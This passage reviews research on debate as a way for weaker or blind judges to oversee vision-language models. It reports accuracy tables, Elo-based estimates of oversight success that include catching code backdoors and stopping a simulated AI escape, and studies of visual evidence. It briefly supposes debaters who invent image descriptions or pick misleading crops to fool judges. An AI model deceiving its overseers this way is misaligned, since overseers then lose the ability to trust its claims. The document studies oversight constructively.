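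Whenever two models answered a question differently, they debated it for two rounds. Each defended its own answer, whereas debaters in earlier experiments had usually argued for an assigned position. Each also described the picture in writing. In one example, the picture shows passengers on a canal boat, and the question is whether the blue umbrella is under the black one.

The judge read the question, both descriptions and the arguments. Adhikari and Lapata explain in an earlier version of the paper that the judge had to rate each debater's statements for relevance, plausibility and detail, and check that they agreed with that debater's own description. The judge could reject both answers on multiple-choice questions. For comparison, each model also argued alone as a consultant on the same questions.

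| Model (% correct on questions where it disagreed with another model) | Its own answers | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |

Debate did best in every row, but the last column is the judge's accuracy over all the debates a model took part in. Molmo-O's accuracy appears to double because its opponent was often right and the judge could side with the opponent. The row for Qwen2.5-VL, the best model, is a harder test. Someone who always trusted that model would have been right in 55.0% of its disagreements, while the debate judge was right in 60.5%. Consultancy, in which the judge questioned the model alone, reached 59.9%, so adding an opponent improved accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

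The judge still did much better than chance. Averaged over the four models, the debaters were right about 42% of the time. Two debaters who disagree can't both be right, so one of them was right in roughly 84% of debates. The judge chose the right answer in about 59% of all debates, or around 70% of those in which one debater was right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two.

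Debate also made the judge harder to fool. As consultants, all the models except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than they were right. In debates, a model's win rate roughly matched its accuracy. But debate lowered the judge's accuracy when the two models were badly matched. This happened when Molmo-O faced the much stronger Qwen2.5-VL on MME, presumably because the judge sometimes sided with Molmo-O.

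### Training on the verdicts

Adhikari and Lapata then extracted the reasoning from the judge's verdicts and trained four 7B models to produce it from the image and question. They tested each model on a benchmark that wasn't used to train it.

| Student (% correct over all three benchmarks) | Before training | After training on consultancy verdicts | After training on debate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
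| LLaVA 1.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.4 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.1 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73.0 | 75.2 | 77.2 |

Gains of 4 to 8 points are impressive for training data that no person labeled and that came from a judge that couldn't see the images. It's less clear that the accuracy of the verdicts caused the gains. Except with LLaVA 1.5, the consultancy verdicts worked almost as well as the debate verdicts, although more of them were wrong. The students may have gained mainly from practice in writing out their reasoning. Consultancy also supplied about twice as many examples, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A control group trained on the reasoning behind randomly chosen verdicts would help show whether accuracy mattered.

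The improvement also varied by benchmark. MME makes up almost two thirds of the questions in these totals, and most models improved a lot on it. But Qwen2-VL's score on MathVista fell from 56.7% to 53.0% after training on debates.

### A judge with no sight but better reasoning

The judge couldn't see, but it was more than four times the size of the debaters and had learned to reason from a stronger model. Many of the questions involved mathematics or college subjects, where a good reasoner can spot a faulty calculation without looking at the diagram. People who supervise superhuman perception may not reason better than the models they supervise. The experiment also measured the gain over the debaters' accuracy, not over what the judge could have achieved from the question and the two descriptions alone, so we can't tell how much the arguments contributed.

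The debaters' wrong answers were sincere mistakes, which often leave inconsistencies for a judge to find. A model trained to win debates might learn to invent a description of the image that fits its answer perfectly. It could also win by offering more detail, since *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* found that AI judges often prefer the more informative answer even when they can recognise that it conflicts with the image.

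The judge heard only questions on which the two models, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, disagreed. The models gave the same answer to 387 of the 847 MMMU questions, although each got fewer than half of them right. A judge who hears only disagreements can't correct a mistake that both models make. Goel and colleagues found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, so this problem could grow as models improve.

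The judge also could not inspect the picture. The Molmo models can point to a spot in an image, but that is little help to a judge who can't see it. Suppose two models disagree about whether a parking meter charges $4 or $7. The judge can catch a debater who contradicts itself, but either price fits the rest of the street equally well. Cross-examination worked on the cat's eye because a false claim about the eye had implications for the pixels around it, while a false claim about an isolated detail has far fewer.

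### When the judge lacks ability

Kenton and colleagues compared judges who lacked information with judges who lacked ability. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than when answering without the article. Judges did better still when they read the article themselves. The debaters could quote the article, and a tool confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Adhikari and Lapata's judge had no verified evidence of this kind.

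When the judge and debaters had the same material, the results were mixed. Debate helped GPT-3.5 as a judge, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate. It also hurt Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Debate made no significant difference on MMMU questions with pictures, but that result has little bearing on judges who cannot see the image, because the judge saw the picture and was the same model as the debaters.

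Better judgements could also supply better training data. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate improves a weak judge's labels for a stronger model's answers. A proposer solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a critic, a copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed with the solution. The judge saw the whole problem and decided whether the solution was right. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well just by accepting everything.

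| Task | Proposer and critic (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
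| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

In the three successful pairings, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. The critic in these pairings was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections for itself. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts. With one, it did so in only 16 to 31%, and mostly summarised what the critic had said. This explanation of why some pairings succeeded is still tentative, since there were only five pairings.

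Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals changed very few verdicts. That suggests a short procedure in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and the judge decides. Elasky and colleagues measured the quality of the labels but didn't train a model on them.

Their critics could offer objections the judge could test, for example by giving an input that makes a program fail. But a judge who can't see a photograph can't test a critic's objection that there is no fence in it, and a better critic wouldn't change that.

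A wide gap in general ability also makes supervision harder. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how much harder, using Elo ratings of the kind that chess players have. If the supervisor's rating in a game is $E_G$ and the other system's is $E_H$, the supervisor wins with probability

$$
p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}
$$

so a player rated 400 points lower should win about one game in 11. The ratings for a particular game can differ from those for general ability, because extra intelligence helps more in some games than in others. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games and estimated how often supervision would succeed when the system was 400 points ahead in general ability. They let the supervisor work through a chain of intermediate models where that helped.

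| Game | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the impostor in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Supervision succeeded even less often when the supervised system was stronger. Debate did best because smarter judges made better decisions and smarter debaters were no harder to judge. But even in debate, supervision would fail about half the time, and the debaters in these games had no image that was hidden from the judges.

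### Showing the judge part of the picture

A debater can enlarge the relevant part of a picture so that the judge can check some claims about it directly. Models often shrink large pictures before processing them, so a close-up can restore a detail that the judge would otherwise miss.

In *Look Where It Counts*, Tiwari, Naik and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B multiple-choice questions about high-resolution photographs, and in most conditions showed it a crop along with the full image. To let the model choose its own crop, they tried 16 crops and kept the one that made the model most confident in its answer.

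| What the model saw | Small details, 115 questions | Relative positions, 76 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 70.4% | 75.0% |
| With a random crop | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| With the crop that made the model most certain | 85.2% | 80.3% |
| With the crop that made the model least certain | 67.8% | 64.5% |
| With an exact crop of the objects in question | 100% | 72.4% |

An exact crop fixed every error about small details but didn't help with questions about where objects were relative to each other. Tiwari and colleagues argue that a tight crop removes the surroundings that such questions depend on. This makes sense for a judge who sees only the crop, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy on these questions fell from 75.0% to 72.4%, a difference of two questions, and the model could still see the full image. With the worst crops, it answered eight fewer questions correctly, which suggests that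 a dishonest debater could lower a judge's accuracy somewhat by choosing what to enlarge.

Marking a region on the whole image, instead of cropping to it, keeps the surroundings visible. *R-CoV* (2026), a method for catching invented objects, worked better with a thin red box drawn on the image than with a crop. But a box can mislead if it surrounds the wrong object, as happened with Cai and colleagues' judges.

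Even a small judge can learn to assess this kind of evidence. In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rate whether a stronger model had zoomed in on the right place and whether the crop supported its answer. They measured the share of answers the judge could accept while keeping errors among them to 5%. On questions about small details, it could accept 23.1% of the answers by OpenAI's o3, while a judge trained only to predict correctness could accept almost none. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share rose from 40.7% to 95.0%.

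On a harder set that included diagrams, tables and satellite images, the small judge could accept only 1.7% of o3's answers and 12.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Training it also required questions with known answers and known locations for the relevant objects, and nobody could supply those answers and locations for claims that people can't check.

*Debate with Images*, by Fang, Hou and colleagues, combined visual evidence with debate. Judges had to decide whether a model's answer misrepresented what it had understood from a picture, for example by advertising a beach cheerfully and leaving out the pollution it had detected. Debaters could zoom in, draw boxes or add other marks to support their case.

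| Judge (% agreement with human labels) | No debate | Debate in words | Debate with visual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 73.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 79.9 | 82.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1 | 74.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.6 | 72.0 | 77.3 |

Adding visual evidence to a debate in words raised the judge's score by 2 to 6 points. The total scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that always said "deceptive" would have scored about 71%, the share of answers that people had labeled deceptive. Zooming in was the most useful single tool. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, accuracy was 73.3% when zooming was the debaters' only tool and 68.4% when they could use every tool.

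The judges in these experiments with photographs could see the whole picture throughout. Of the experiments here, only the digit game tested a judge who saw just the parts of a picture that the debaters chose to reveal, and its pictures were very simple.

### Evidence that nobody can point to

It is hard for a debater to prove with a crop that something is absent. To prove that a street has no fence, an honest debater would have to show the whole street, though they could challenge the liar to point to the fence. The judge should therefore require any debater who claims that something is present to show where it is. The digit game had no such rule, which is partly why the judge could mistake a 5 for an 8.

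Cropping also fails when the evidence is spread across the image, as it seems to be in the X-rays from which a network can identify a patient's race. The texture measurements that predict pancreatic cancer come from the whole pancreas, so enlarging one patch wouldn't help a radiologist either.

Debate could still settle part of such a dispute. If two models disagreed about how often two brightness values occur side by side, they could keep dividing the scan, as with the chairs, until the judge could count the pixels in one small patch. The judge would then know whether the measurement was correct, but not whether it was a sign of cancer. To argue about the second question, the debaters would need scans from patients whose later diagnoses were recorded.

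A judge who can't inspect the evidence could also test how well the debaters perceive images. *Multi-Agent Undercover Gaming* alters a picture and checks which debaters can identify the change, to find the ones that are hallucinating. An editor can add a fence to a photograph, but nobody knows how to paint a realistic early tumour that no specialist can see. The judge could instead mix in archived scans with known outcomes and give less weight to a debater that gets those wrong.
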